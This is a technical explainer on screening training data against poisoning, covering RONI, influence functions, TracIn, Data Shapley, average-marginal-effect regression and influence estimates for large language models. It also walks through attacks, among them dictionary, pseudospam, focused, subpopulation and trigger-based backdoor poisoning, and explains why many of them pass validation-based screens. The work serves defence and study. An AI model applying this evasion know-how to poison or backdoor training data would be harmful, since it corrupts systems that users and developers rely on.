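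RONI was not among the five, but its mechanism suggests that contamination would weaken it differently at each place. If dictionary emails make up 1% of the mail, 63% of base sets of 100 messages will contain at least one. In those sets, ham that depends on rare words is already "unsure" before RONI tests the candidate. RONI counts only ham that the filter labels "ham", so a message that moves from "unsure" to "spam" adds nothing to the measured loss, and the second dictionary email appears less harmful than the first.

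The calibration set is more fragile. If the effects of 50 calibration emails have a standard deviation of 1.5 messages, the cut-off is −4.5. Replacing one of them with a dictionary email that reduces the number of correctly classified ham messages by 20 moves the cut-off to about −9.5, so an attack email that reduces the number by nine now passes. A later chapter of Nelson's thesis, on detecting unusual network traffic, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, because a few extreme values barely affect it. Using it in place of RONI's standard deviation would help, but if more than half of the calibration emails change no predictions, the median absolute deviation is zero and the screen will reject every candidate that does any measurable harm.

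A contaminated validation set can make the screen reject good training data. Nelson describes a "pseudospam" attack, in which the attacker sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the same headers as the attacker's advertisements. Some recipients file these emails as legitimate, and the filter learns to treat the headers as a sign of legitimate mail. Attack emails amounting to about 1% of the training set raised the share of the attacker's spam that the filter misclassified from about 10% to more than 80%. Suppose a few of these emails are also in the validation set, labelled as ham. When a user correctly marks the attacker's next advertisement as spam, training on it makes the filter associate the headers with spam again. The filter then stops recognizing the planted emails as ham, and the screen may reject the user's label because it appears to harm the classification of legitimate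 mail.

### Starting without clean data

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018), which proposes a different defense for spam filters, separates retraining, where the defender has already built a clean model, from first training, where the poison may be present from the start. According to the paper, first training is the harder case, and no earlier defense was known to have succeeded there. RONI in its original form belongs to the retraining case.

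The stepwise variant in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* is meant for defenders without that advantage. Its lenient first pass should remove only the most harmful points, so that the next, stricter pass compares candidates against cleaner data and can detect smaller harms. This can work if the worst poisons stand out even against a contaminated base set. If the poison is common enough to mask its own effect, as with the dictionary emails above, the first pass removes little and later passes still compare candidates against contaminated data. Losses of honest points also add up over the passes. If each pass removed 3% of the remaining honest points, five passes would remove 14%.

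In the paper's tests, the screen caught none of the poisoned apps in the 97 malware attacks for which it finished running. Each of those attacks targeted a single app, so the result is little evidence of how the stepwise version would do against a dictionary attack. The researchers did not run the screen on the image classifier because each threshold level would have required training more than 50,000 networks.

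Zeng and colleagues instead start by automatically finding a clean subset to use as the base set. The subset needs to be clean, but the defender can discard almost all of the data, clean examples included, since a base set smaller than 1% of the data is often enough. Their method looks for the split of the data on which a model trained on one part does worst on the other, assuming that poisoned data differ in distribution from clean data and will gather on one side. They report subsets with no poison in them across a wide range of attacks, whereas several older tools did worse than random selection. Outlier filters rely on a similar assumption, and Koh and colleagues defeated them with attacks designed for the purpose, so Zeng's method needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works.

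### Honest data of a new kind

Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on it alone and ignore everything else. Screening is therefore useful when the trusted set is small, and they call it an open question whether a defender with a small set can defeat attackers without also rejecting clean points that are unlike anything in it.

Nelson, like Barreno and colleagues, warns that RONI may refuse new kinds of spam, and SpamBayes scores show how this can happen. Take a base set of 50 ham and 50 spam emails in which "invoice" appears in five ham messages and "remittance" in one. The first fake invoice then arrives, containing both words, and the user marks it as spam. Training on it raises the score of "invoice" from 0.08 to 0.21 and that of "remittance" from 0.25 to 0.50, where the filter ignores it. Some genuine business mail in the validation set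 is now classified as "unsure", which the screen records as a loss.

Training on the new example would let the filter recognize the next fake invoice, but the validation set contains no fake invoices, so this gain never appears in the score. Even if it did, Nelson's rule checks ham and spam separately, so a gain on spam cannot offset a loss on ham. As long as the screen keeps the first fake invoices out of the base set, the filter learns nothing about them, and the screen rejects the hundredth for the same reason as the first. A spammer gains from this without poisoning anything, by making advertisements resemble business mail, which spammers want to do anyway.

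Nelson's false-rejection rate of about 3% does not measure how often the defense rejects legitimate data that is unlike the validation set. The base sets, validation sets and candidates were all random samples from one email collection, so the candidates contained almost nothing new. A filter retrained every week to keep up with changing mail would constantly receive new kinds of message, and its false-rejection rate would probably be higher. Federated learning has a similar problem, since honest participants may hold data unlike the server's.

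Defenders can add recent mail to the validation set, but somebody must check it first, and the pseudospam attack targets that step. It is simpler to hold refused messages for a person to review instead of deleting them. At Nelson's rate, that means holding about 30 honest emails in every 1,000. The reviewer cannot use the labels to tell a dictionary email from a fake invoice, because both are correctly marked as spam, but a dictionary email of 90,000 words is easy to recognize from its text.

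## What the test costs and how it is approximated

The screen requires training at least one new model for every candidate point. This takes little compute for a spam filter that counts words, but for most other models the compute required determines whether anyone can use the screen.

### Counting the trainings

In Nelson's refined procedure, the three models trained without the candidate depend only on the base sets, so the defender can train them once and reuse them. Each candidate then needs three new models. With K pairs, m calibration messages and N candidates,

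number of trainings = K × (1 + m + N)

With three pairs of base and validation sets, 50 calibration messages and 1,000 candidates, the test requires 3,153 training runs. Drawing fresh base sets for every candidate would require about twice as many.

Retraining SpamBayes this many times is easy, because the defender can remove an email from the filter by subtracting one from the count of each of its words. Most of the work is reclassifying the 100 validation messages with each new model, about 315,000 classifications in all.

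Few other learning algorithms have such a shortcut, and a defender without a trusted inbox has to treat every training point as a candidate. The image classifier in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* learned from 50,000 pictures, so each threshold level would require training about 50,000 networks. At ten minutes each, that would take one processor almost a year. The real training time would probably be longer, because the paper's algorithm for tRONI draws new subsets for every candidate and checks that models trained on them work, so it cannot reuse any model. With three subsets per picture, each level would need about 300,000 trainings.

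The paper also tested a system that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. Its training set was smaller, with about 1,150 organizations and 74 features for each, but RONI still consistently timed out while training the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. On Drebin, RONI finished for 97 attacks, about a ninth of those that had succeeded.

### Influence functions

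An influence estimate approximates a point's marginal impact from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a classic version from statistics into modern machine learning. It works with the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. Training looks for the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the average loss as low as possible. Giving one example slightly more weight moves this lowest point slightly, and calculus gives the direction and size of the move. In a training set of n points, including an example amounts to giving it a weight of 1/n, so

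change in validation loss ≈ −(1/n) × g_V · H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the candidate's loss, which lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases, and g_V is the gradient of the average loss on the validation set. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A positive result means the candidate makes the model worse on the validation set.

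For example, a model with one parameter that estimates the average of the training values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 gives an estimate of 2. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the value 10 is −8. The formula predicts that removing this value would change the estimate by −8/5, or −1.6, but the true change is −2.

Inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters and n training examples, too many for a large network. Koh and Liang instead approximate the single vector H⁻¹g_V through repeated multiplications, each requiring about as much computation as one example's gradient. In a test on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, 50,000 of these multiplications gave accurate estimates. A defender would compute the vector once, or twice to keep Nelson's separate checks on ham and spam, and then multiply it by each candidate's gradient.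 Scoring the whole training set therefore takes about as much computation as a few passes over the data. The estimate tracks loss, which changes smoothly, so it can reveal harm too small to flip any validation prediction.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the predicted changes closely matched those from real retraining. For a neural network that had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential points, though this network had only 2,616 parameters. The estimates for a linear support vector machine were poor until Koh and Liang smoothed out a sharp corner in its loss function, which raised the correlation to 0.95. Drebin uses this type of classifier, so influence estimates might have worked as a substitute where RONI timed out.

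The error in the five-value example is typical. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on image, email and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removal, especially when the model had about as many parameters as training points, or more. This happens because the formula includes the removed point among the data that limit how far the model moves. The paper corrects for this by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the point's share of that limiting effect. In the example h is 1/5, so the estimate of −1.6 becomes −1.6 / 0.8 = −2, which is correct. For logistic regression the correction adds almost no computation.

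Underestimation makes harmful points look less harmful, so a screen may let them through. It is largest for points with unusual features, which have a high h. On one set of cat and dog images, the ordinary estimates ranked the removed groups by effect in the wrong order. The corrected estimates ranked them correctly, but they still add up the effects of single points, so they can miss part of a group's collective effect.

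Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on corrupted data. They flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 Enron emails and ranked every email by its self-influence, meaning its influence on its own loss. A simulated reviewer who checked emails in that order repaired the data faster than one who checked them in order of training loss or at random. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a model has to adjust specifically to fit a mislabelled example, because the rest of the data do not support it. Self-influence does not use a validation set. Like an outlier filter, it measures how badly a point fits with the others, so its success is only weak evidence that influence estimates can replace the test of validation harm.

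### Gradients summed over training

Influence functions start from the finished model. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead followed the loss while training was under way. When a model trains on a point z, it moves its parameters a small step against the gradient g_z. If the step size is η, the validation loss falls by about η × g_V · g_z. The fall is negative, and the point harmful, when the two gradients point in opposing directions. Summing these changes over every step that used z would give its total effect, but that would mean replaying the whole training run. Their method, TracIn, uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

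score of z = Σ η_i × g_V(θ_i) · g_z(θ_i)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and θ_i is the model's parameters at checkpoint i. The defender needs one gradient per candidate per checkpoint and no Hessian. On the CIFAR-10 images, Garima and colleagues used nine checkpoints from a run of 270 passes over the data, so scoring took nine passes, and they computed gradients only for the network's last layer. The formula also applies to a point the model has never trained on, where it estimates what would have happened if the model had seen that point at each checkpoint. A defender with a trusted model and its checkpoints could therefore score new candidates without training anything.

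The approximation treats each training step as small and skips most of the steps. In a small network trained on digits, the predicted change in loss at each step correlated at 0.978 with the real change, so treating the steps as small caused little error. Skipping most of the steps causes more error. One checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last one did, because gradients shrink once the loss flattens out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

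TracIn also differs from retraining in that it measures what a point contributed to the actual training run, while retraining shows how the model would have turned out without the point. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain copies, because deleting one of several identical points may change nothing even if the copies together have a large effect. An attacker who sends the same email a hundred times creates this situation once some copies have reached the base set.

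To test detection, they relabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. When they ranked the images by self-influence, the first fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, compared with fewer than 50% for influence functions and another method. The ranking would help a human reviewer but make a poor automatic rule. The first fifth contains 10,000 images, of which a little over 4,000 were mislabelled, so a defender who deleted all 10,000 would lose nearly 6,000 correctly labelled images, about 13% of the total correctly labelled.

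### Data Shapley values

RONI measures a candidate's effect on base sets of a single size. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed averaging over base sets of every size, using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. For a data set D of n points,

value of z = (1/n) × Σ [A(S ∪ {z}) − A(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of D that leaves out z, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of these subsets that are the same size as S. A(S) is performance on the validation set, as before, so each term in square brackets is a marginal impact. Harmful points have negative values.

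An exact calculation would need a model for every subset, which means more than a million models for 20 points. Ghorbani and Zou instead shuffle the data, add the points one by one, and record how performance changes at each step. One shuffle gives one marginal impact for each of the n points and takes at most n trainings. They stop a shuffle early once the model performs about as well as one trained on all the data, count the impact of the remaining points as zero, and repeat with new shuffles until each point's average impact settles. Each step still retrains the model, so the method saves computation by skipping the late steps, where one more point hardly matters.

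One experiment used three data sets with deliberately planted wrong labels: 600 among 3,000 emails, and 100 among 1,000 images in each of two picture collections. Checking points from the lowest value upward found the wrong labels early in all three. Leave-one-out scores did reasonably well for logistic regression but were close to random for the other two models, one of which was a Naive Bayes spam filter, a close relative of SpamBayes. Removing one ordinary mislabelled email from 3,000 has a far smaller effect than adding a dictionary email to one of RONI's small base sets.

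*Data Banzhaf* (2022) compares several ways of weighting the subsets when training is noisy. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally. With 10% of labels flipped, it was the best overall at finding the mislabelled points, ahead of Shapley values and leave-one-out.

Shapley values don't require a clean base set, because the subsets come from the data under examination. They still need a validation set, and like RONI they can penalize honest data that differ from it. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centers for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham center had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but healthy and diagnosed patients at Nottingham did not differ significantly in age. A screen that removed data with negative values would have discarded the Nottingham records even though nobody had poisoned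 them.

### Average marginal effect

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* reduces the number of trainings by making each model provide information about many points at once. The quantity it estimates is the average marginal effect (AME):

AME(z) = average over random subsets S of [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)]

U is the behavior the defender wants to explain, such as validation accuracy or the model's confidence in one wrong answer. Each subset is drawn by picking a probability p at random and including each point other than z with that probability. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value.

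The range of sizes matters because a point's effect on the full training set is usually close to zero. In one experiment, 50 poisoned images among 50,000 planted a backdoor. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the backdoor, so removing any single image would have had no visible effect. Single images had a visible effect only in smaller subsets, and nobody could have known the right size in advance.

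The researchers train M models on random subsets of the data, then fit a regression that predicts the models' behavior from which points each subset included. With suitable scaling, a point's coefficient is proportional to its AME. They use LASSO, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. If only k of N points have an effect, M needs to grow only in proportion to k × log N. To set the cut-off, they add dummy variables that had no influence on any subset and see how large their coefficients become by chance. RONI uses Nelson's calibration emails for a similar purpose.

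The table gives results from the researchers' poisoning tests. Precision is the share of flagged points that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned points that the method flagged. The numbers of models follow from the multiples of k × log N that they used.

| Data and attack | Points or sources | Poisoned | Models trained (approx.) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, "Poison Frogs" attack | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
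| CIFAR-10 images, backdoor | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 images, backdoor | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| Handwritten characters by writer, flipped labels | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet photographs by web address, backdoor | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| Amazon reviews by user, backdoor | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

The experiments in the last two rows saved time by fine-tuning an already trained model on each subset instead of training from scratch. The method flags few honest points, but it missed more than 40% of the poison in the two backdoor tests on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The second row took about a twentieth of the trainings that RONI would need for one threshold level. That advantage depends on the poison being rare. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the multiple used in the third row would require about 125,000 models, more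 than testing every image once would take.

In every test in the table, the method also started from a known wrong prediction and traced it back to its causes. That is useful after an attack is discovered, but a defender screening new data has no such prediction to start from.

### Estimates for large models

Retraining a large language model for every document is infeasible, so influence estimates are the only one of these methods that can be used at that scale. Most of the work is computing and storing gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each example's gradient and approximates the Hessian by its most important directions. For the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B, the earlier method LoGRA needed about 1,640 GiB of storage and 13 minutes to answer 1,000 queries. LoRIF needed 81 GiB and 36 seconds, with slightly lower quality. With 647 GiB, its quality was 1.8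 times LoGRA's, as measured by how much one more training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the model's answer. Li and colleagues also applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

These savings matter most when someone runs many queries on the same data. A screen with a fixed validation set needs only one or two, so it could compute each example's gradient, use it and discard it. It would still need a gradient for every example, which Li and colleagues describe as a substantial amount of computation for models that train for only a few passes over the data. They have not tested the method on full pretraining data.

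A more serious concern is how well the estimates match real retraining. Li and colleagues removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) after each removal. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for about 2,500 training runs in total. The rank correlation between LoRIF's estimates and the measured effects averaged 0.40, against 0.36 for LoGRA. The estimates are informative, but a defender who rejected the worst-scoring 1% of examples would discard many harmless ones and keep many harmful ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training data.

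### Manipulating the scores

If the defender estimates the harm instead of retraining to measure it, the attacker only has to keep the estimate low, and the true harm can be larger.

Most research on manipulation concerns contributors who inflate their scores because a company pays them according to the value of their data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes attacks on influence functions for this purpose, and others that distort the scores to make a later model less fair. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) measures how much contributors can gain. With one attack, a contributor with 3.5% of the data raised their share of the payments from 1.5% to 4.4% under Data Shapley and from 5.0% to 10.0% under influence functions, without knowing which method the developer would use. A second kind of attack roughly doubled the share under both methods.

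*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that attackers can also manipulate a related score, which measures how strongly a model memorizes each example. The attack needs only the model's outputs and modest computing power, and it worked on several image classification tasks.

Like a dishonest seller, a poisoner wants high value scores, because a point that looks valuable passes the screen. But the seller's data need not damage the model, so these results do not show that one point can do serious harm and still score well. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied participants who manipulate scores while keeping the model's performance high.

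Rubinstein and Hopkins tested a case closer to data poisoning. They added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data of a classifier that separates trucks from automobiles, then estimated how much removing the copy would change the prediction for that image. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect, while the corrected version was much more accurate. They conclude that such simple poisons would get past a detector that uses ordinary influence functions, but they do not expect their correction to be a secure general defense either.

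Scores can also shift without an attack. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that adding noise or removing a few examples can significantly change which points rank as most influential. Under a standard measure of changes in the data, its analysis could not guarantee the order of any pair of points. This doesn't mean every pair would swap, but a defender has little basis for treating a small difference in score as meaningful.

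A defender could combine the two approaches by estimating every candidate's impact and retraining only for those with the worst estimates. With 50,000 images and three base sets, retraining for the worst 1% would take about 1,500 trainings instead of 150,000. Retraining would also clear many benign points the estimate wrongly flagged. It would not catch a poisoned point with a harmless-looking estimate, because that point would never reach the retraining stage.

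## Why poisons aimed at a few inputs pass the test

Even if a defender could retrain the model for every candidate point, the screen would measure harm only on the validation set. An attack on one email or one kind of photograph mainly harms predictions on inputs outside that set. A short calculation shows how much of that harm can affect the screen's score.

### The most harm a small region can cause

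Suppose that poisoned data change a model's predictions only in a region R of the possible inputs, and that a fraction m of the inputs the model meets fall in R. Let h be the model trained without the poison and h′ the model trained with it. The two agree on every input outside R, so only inputs inside R can make their error rates differ. At worst, h gets every input in R right and h′ gets every one wrong. Hence

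error(h′) − error(h) ≤ m

A rejection threshold above m would let the poison through even if the defender had unlimited validation data. With a limited sample, the defender may also miss the region entirely. If the defender draws n validation points at random,

P(no validation point falls in R) = (1 − m)^n

If a poison affects one input in 10,000 and the validation set holds 1,000 points, the probability that the set contains no affected input is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. In those cases the marginal impact is exactly zero. In nearly all the others, the set contains one affected input and accuracy drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. A screen that tolerates a loss of one percentage point would reject the poison only if it caused more than ten such errors, which practically never happens.

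Collecting more validation data helps slowly. With 30,000 points, the defender has a 95% chance of including at least one affected input, but would expect only three, and these have to stand out from predictions that flip for other reasons. If a share f of predictions flips by chance, the score has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). For a true loss of m to reach three standard deviations, the defender needs

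n ≥ 9f / m²

With m at 0.0001 and f at 0.001, that is 900,000 labelled examples.

Two details help the defender slightly. First, the bound covers errors, not loss, so a poison that flips predictions in a tiny region may also shift the model's confidence over a wider one, and an influence estimate could detect that shift. Second, RONI tests emails on models trained on small base sets, which magnify each email's effect, so the region of flipped predictions is larger in those models than in one trained on the full dataset.

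### Attacks on one email or one sender

In the focused attack, a contractor sends spam that contains the words of a rival's expected bid. Nelson and colleagues found that the first version of RONI could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam. To see why, suppose the rival's product name appears nowhere in the base set or the validation set. Training on one attack email raises the name's spam score from 0.50 to 0.75, but the higher score changes no predictions because no validation email contains the name. Ten such emails in the real inbox raise the score to 0.95, which makes the filter more likely to classify the bid as spam because the bid contains the name.

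Nelson notes in the thesis that the attack email also adds one to the count of spam emails without adding to the spam count of any word it leaves out, so the scores of many of those words fall slightly. The attack may therefore improve the filter a little for legitimate mail unrelated to the bid.

Some of the target's words, such as "meeting" or "attached", also occur in other people's mail, which can reveal the attack. Nelson tested the refined version of RONI on focused attacks that made up 1% of inboxes of about 1,000 messages. The screen removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The table shows how the filter classified the target emails, averaged over 35 attacks. The filter marked the remainder "unsure".

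| Target's words guessed | Labelled ham, no screen | Labelled ham, after RONI | Labelled spam, no screen | Labelled spam, after RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

When the attacker guessed every word in the target email, only 21% of the targets still reached the inbox after screening. RONI had removed a similar share of the attack emails, 25%, which suggests that it usually removed either all the emails aimed at a given target or none of them. This is plausible because emails aimed at the same target contain the same guessed words and should have similar marginal impacts. For most targets, then, nearly all the attack emails stayed in the training data.

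The attack also does well in larger inboxes. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails containing half of the target's words caused the filter to mark more than 90% of targets as spam or unsure. In the 2008 experiments, the figure was only 32% for 100 attack emails in an inbox of 5,000. Nelson then changed the attacker to always know exactly half of the words, instead of guessing each with a probability of one half, and used only targets longer than 100 words or other tokens.

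The pseudospam attack, which puts harmless text under a spammer's usual headers, targets one sender's mail. Nelson found that it hardly affected other mail. The filter still caught other spammers' messages because they generally have different headers. Legitimate messages may have received lower spam scores because they shared words with the newspaper articles in the attack emails. Nelson does not report testing RONI against this attack in the thesis.

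RONI counts losses on spam separately, but the losses appear only if the validation set contains the attacker's own advertisements. If the attacker sends one in every 1,000 spam messages, there is an 86% chance that RONI's three validation sets contain none of the attacker's messages. A defender who has already received a lot of the attacker's spam has a better chance of detecting the losses, since some of that spam will be in the validation set.

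### Attacks on a subpopulation

Between a single email and all email lie groups of similar inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who wants a classifier to fail on one such group and work normally on everyone else. They measure the attack by two numbers:

target damage = rise in the error rate inside the group

collateral damage = rise in the error rate outside the group

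The attacker does not see the victim's training data but has a separate sample from the same source. The attacker can choose a group of inputs to target by known attributes, such as education, race and gender in census records, or can train a model on the separate sample and cluster the examples by the model's internal representations. Clusters usually gave stronger attacks, probably because a model can change its answer for inputs that it represents similarly without affecting the rest. The attacker then takes examples from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the data that the victim will collect.

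The table gives averages over the five most damaged clusters in each data set. Each attack used about as many poisoned points as the targeted cluster had honest ones.

| Data and task | Poisoned points (approx.) | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object | 181 | 62 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace, gender from photographs of faces | 38 | 39 points | 2.9 points |
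| UCI Adult, income from census records | 45 | 34 points | 1.4 points |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 136 | 13 points | 0.5 points |

These are the worst cases out of many clusters, and the attack on film reviews needed twice as much poison to do serious damage. Still, the CIFAR-10 result shows how little such an attack changes overall accuracy. The victim trained on 25,000 pictures, so a cluster of this size is about 0.7% of the data. Raising the error rate by 62 points on 0.7% of inputs adds less than half a point to the overall error. Collateral damage to other inputs adds more than that, and the total loss of accuracy is a little under two points. If the effects added up, each poisoned picture would lower accuracy by about 0.01 points, a tenth of the smallest change that 1,000 validation pictures can detect.

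Jagielski and colleagues tested five defenses, none of which compares models on held-out data. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and drops the points it fits worst. It eliminated the damage to one group of faces, a 48-point rise in the error rate, but on another group the damage went from 24 points to 26. When poisoned points outnumber honest ones within a group, the model learns the wrong label for that group and fits the honest points badly, so TRIM removes them and makes the attack stronger. Activation clustering, which looks for odd groups in a network's internal representations, found every poisoned face in one test. But it also threw out a quarter of the training set, and the damage to the group fell only from 22 points to 19.

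The paper also proves that learners cannot resist the attack if they decide about each subpopulation from that subpopulation's data alone. If n training examples fall into k subpopulations, the smallest contains at most n/k of them. An attacker can add that many points and leave the learner with less than an even chance of returning the same model as before. Intuitively, the attacker copies the subpopulation's examples with the opposite label, and nothing in the data indicates which half is genuine. With 25,000 examples in 100 subpopulations, 250 points would be enough.

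The theorem assumes that no human checks anything, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that a carefully annotated and diverse validation set might get around it. The theorem also describes a worst case. In their experiments, no group fell to 0% accuracy, even when poisoned points outnumbered clean ones two to one.

### Why a backdoor leaves accuracy alone

Suppose an attacker adds photographs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "bird", to the training set of an image classifier. The clean photographs contain no such square. A network with enough capacity can learn to output "bird" whenever the square is present and otherwise classify as before, so it can fit the poisoned examples without getting worse on the clean ones. But a dictionary email uses the same words as legitimate mail, so a filter that fits it has to get worse at classifying other mail.

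In the bound, the region R is the set of inputs with the yellow square. Ordinary photographs essentially never fall in it, so m is zero and the chance of missing the region is 100% for any n. A validation set of a million ordinary photographs would be no better than one of a hundred. In Jagielski and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, the attacker wants normal behavior on the entire natural distribution, and the targets are the same inputs with the trigger added.

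A defender who knows the trigger can add it to every validation image, and the region then covers the whole set. Guessing the trigger is hard because it can be any pattern, phrase or combination of features that the attacker can put in an input.

### Some targets are much harder to hit

The bound describes what a screen can detect, not whether an attack will work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much an attack's success depends on its target. They used gradient matching, an attack that changes training images too slightly for people to notice and leaves their labels unchanged. The attacker knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, and altered 1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

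In one experiment, researchers tried to get each of 100 airplane pictures misclassified as each of nine other kinds of object, with eight trials per combination. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked in every trial for 59% of the combinations of picture and wrong class, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

To predict which pictures are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data from different random starting points and recorded whether each network classified a picture correctly after each of 40 passes over the data. The picture's score, called ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of those 4,000 predictions that were correct. A picture with a high score sits well inside its class, and a small amount of poison is unlikely to change how it is classified. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 pictures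 with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

The second figure may overstate the attack's effect. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's chosen answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong class. Xu and colleagues excluded these from a later comparison because they would count as successes even without poisoning.

The attack also works less often with less poison. Dogs are easy targets, and with 1% poisoned data the attack worked in 96% of trials even for high-scoring dogs. With 0.1%, or 50 images, it worked in 26% of trials for high-scoring dogs and 66% for low-scoring ones.

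The score is less useful for the pictures in between. Across 200 randomly chosen targets, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it reached −0.51 for another attack. The score failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, gradient matching succeeded more often for the highest-scoring targets (66% of trials) than for the lowest-scoring ones (25%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the networks not having learned the classes well enough for their predictions during training to be very informative.

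Attacking many inputs at once is harder than attacking one. Jagielski and colleagues used the same attack, also with 500 poisoned images, against sets of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures. When they picked the 30 at random from one class, the attack changed the classification of 7% of them on average, compared with 13% when the 30 came from one cluster. An attacker who tries to affect a larger region is therefore less likely to succeed on each input and more likely to be detected.

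Subpopulations also differ in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. The earlier evidence for this came from simple label flipping, so the differences could have been a result of weak attacks. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested recent attacks on many groups in the Adult census data and still found a wide spread in vulnerability.

### Checking groups of inputs separately

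If a region is too small to noticeably affect the overall score, the defender can score a smaller part of the validation set. Suppose the region R makes up a share m of all inputs and lies inside a group that makes up a share w. A poison that affects only R can then raise the group's error rate by up to m/w, which is 100 percentage points when the group is exactly R.

RONI already divides the validation set into two groups, ham and spam. A defender could divide it further, by customer, language, product or type of malware, but would need to know which divisions matter and have enough labelled examples in each.

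In the Adult data, an attack by Jagielski and colleagues on Black women whose education ended with high school reduced accuracy for that group from 91.4% to 76.7%. A defender who checked results by race, gender and education separately could have missed this, because the damage was concentrated where the three overlap. The experiment used only groups with 10 to 100 records in a data set of about 49,000, so a random validation set of 1,000 would contain only a handful of people from any one group. A validation set with twenty people from the attacked group would have a 96% chance of including at least one whose classification the attack had made worse.

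The defender could instead cluster the validation data by the model's internal representations, as the attacker does. There is some reason to expect the defender's clusters to overlap with the attacker's. When Jagielski and colleagues built the attacker's clusters with a different network from the victim's, the target damage on CIFAR-10 fell from 62 points to 16, so the strongest attacks use groups that also cluster together in the victim model's representations. They did not test clustering the validation data as a defense.

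Testing more groups also raises the chance of rejecting an honest point. With a cut-off of three standard deviations and normally distributed noise, 100 independent tests, one per group, would reject about 12% of honest points, compared with 0.13% for a single test. Moving the cut-off to about 4.2 standard deviations would bring the total back to 0.13%, but the defender would then miss more of the weaker poisons.

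A defender can also list the particular inputs they care about and check them whenever the training data change. Xu and colleagues recommend ranking inputs by their score and giving the lowest-scoring ones extra protection, such as manual inspection or a comparison of several models' answers. This requires having the inputs in advance. The rival's bid has not been written yet, but earlier emails from the same company contain its name and products. Adding those emails to the validation set would make it possible to measure harm from the attack words.

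### Target-aware RONI

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes target-aware RONI (tRONI), which is for a defender who already knows of one wrong prediction. tRONI replaces the validation set with the single input that the model got wrong.

1. The defender starts with an input that the model has misclassified, called the target, and its correct label.
2. The defender chooses a list of thresholds from lenient to strict, a number of subsets and a subset size. The subsets have to be small enough for one point to make a difference.
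3. For each training point, the defender draws that number of random subsets from the points not yet rejected, making sure that a model trained on each subset classifies the target correctly.
4. The defender adds the training point to each subset, retrains, and records how each new model classifies the target.
5. If the share of wrong answers exceeds the current threshold, the defender rejects the point and leaves it out of all later subsets.
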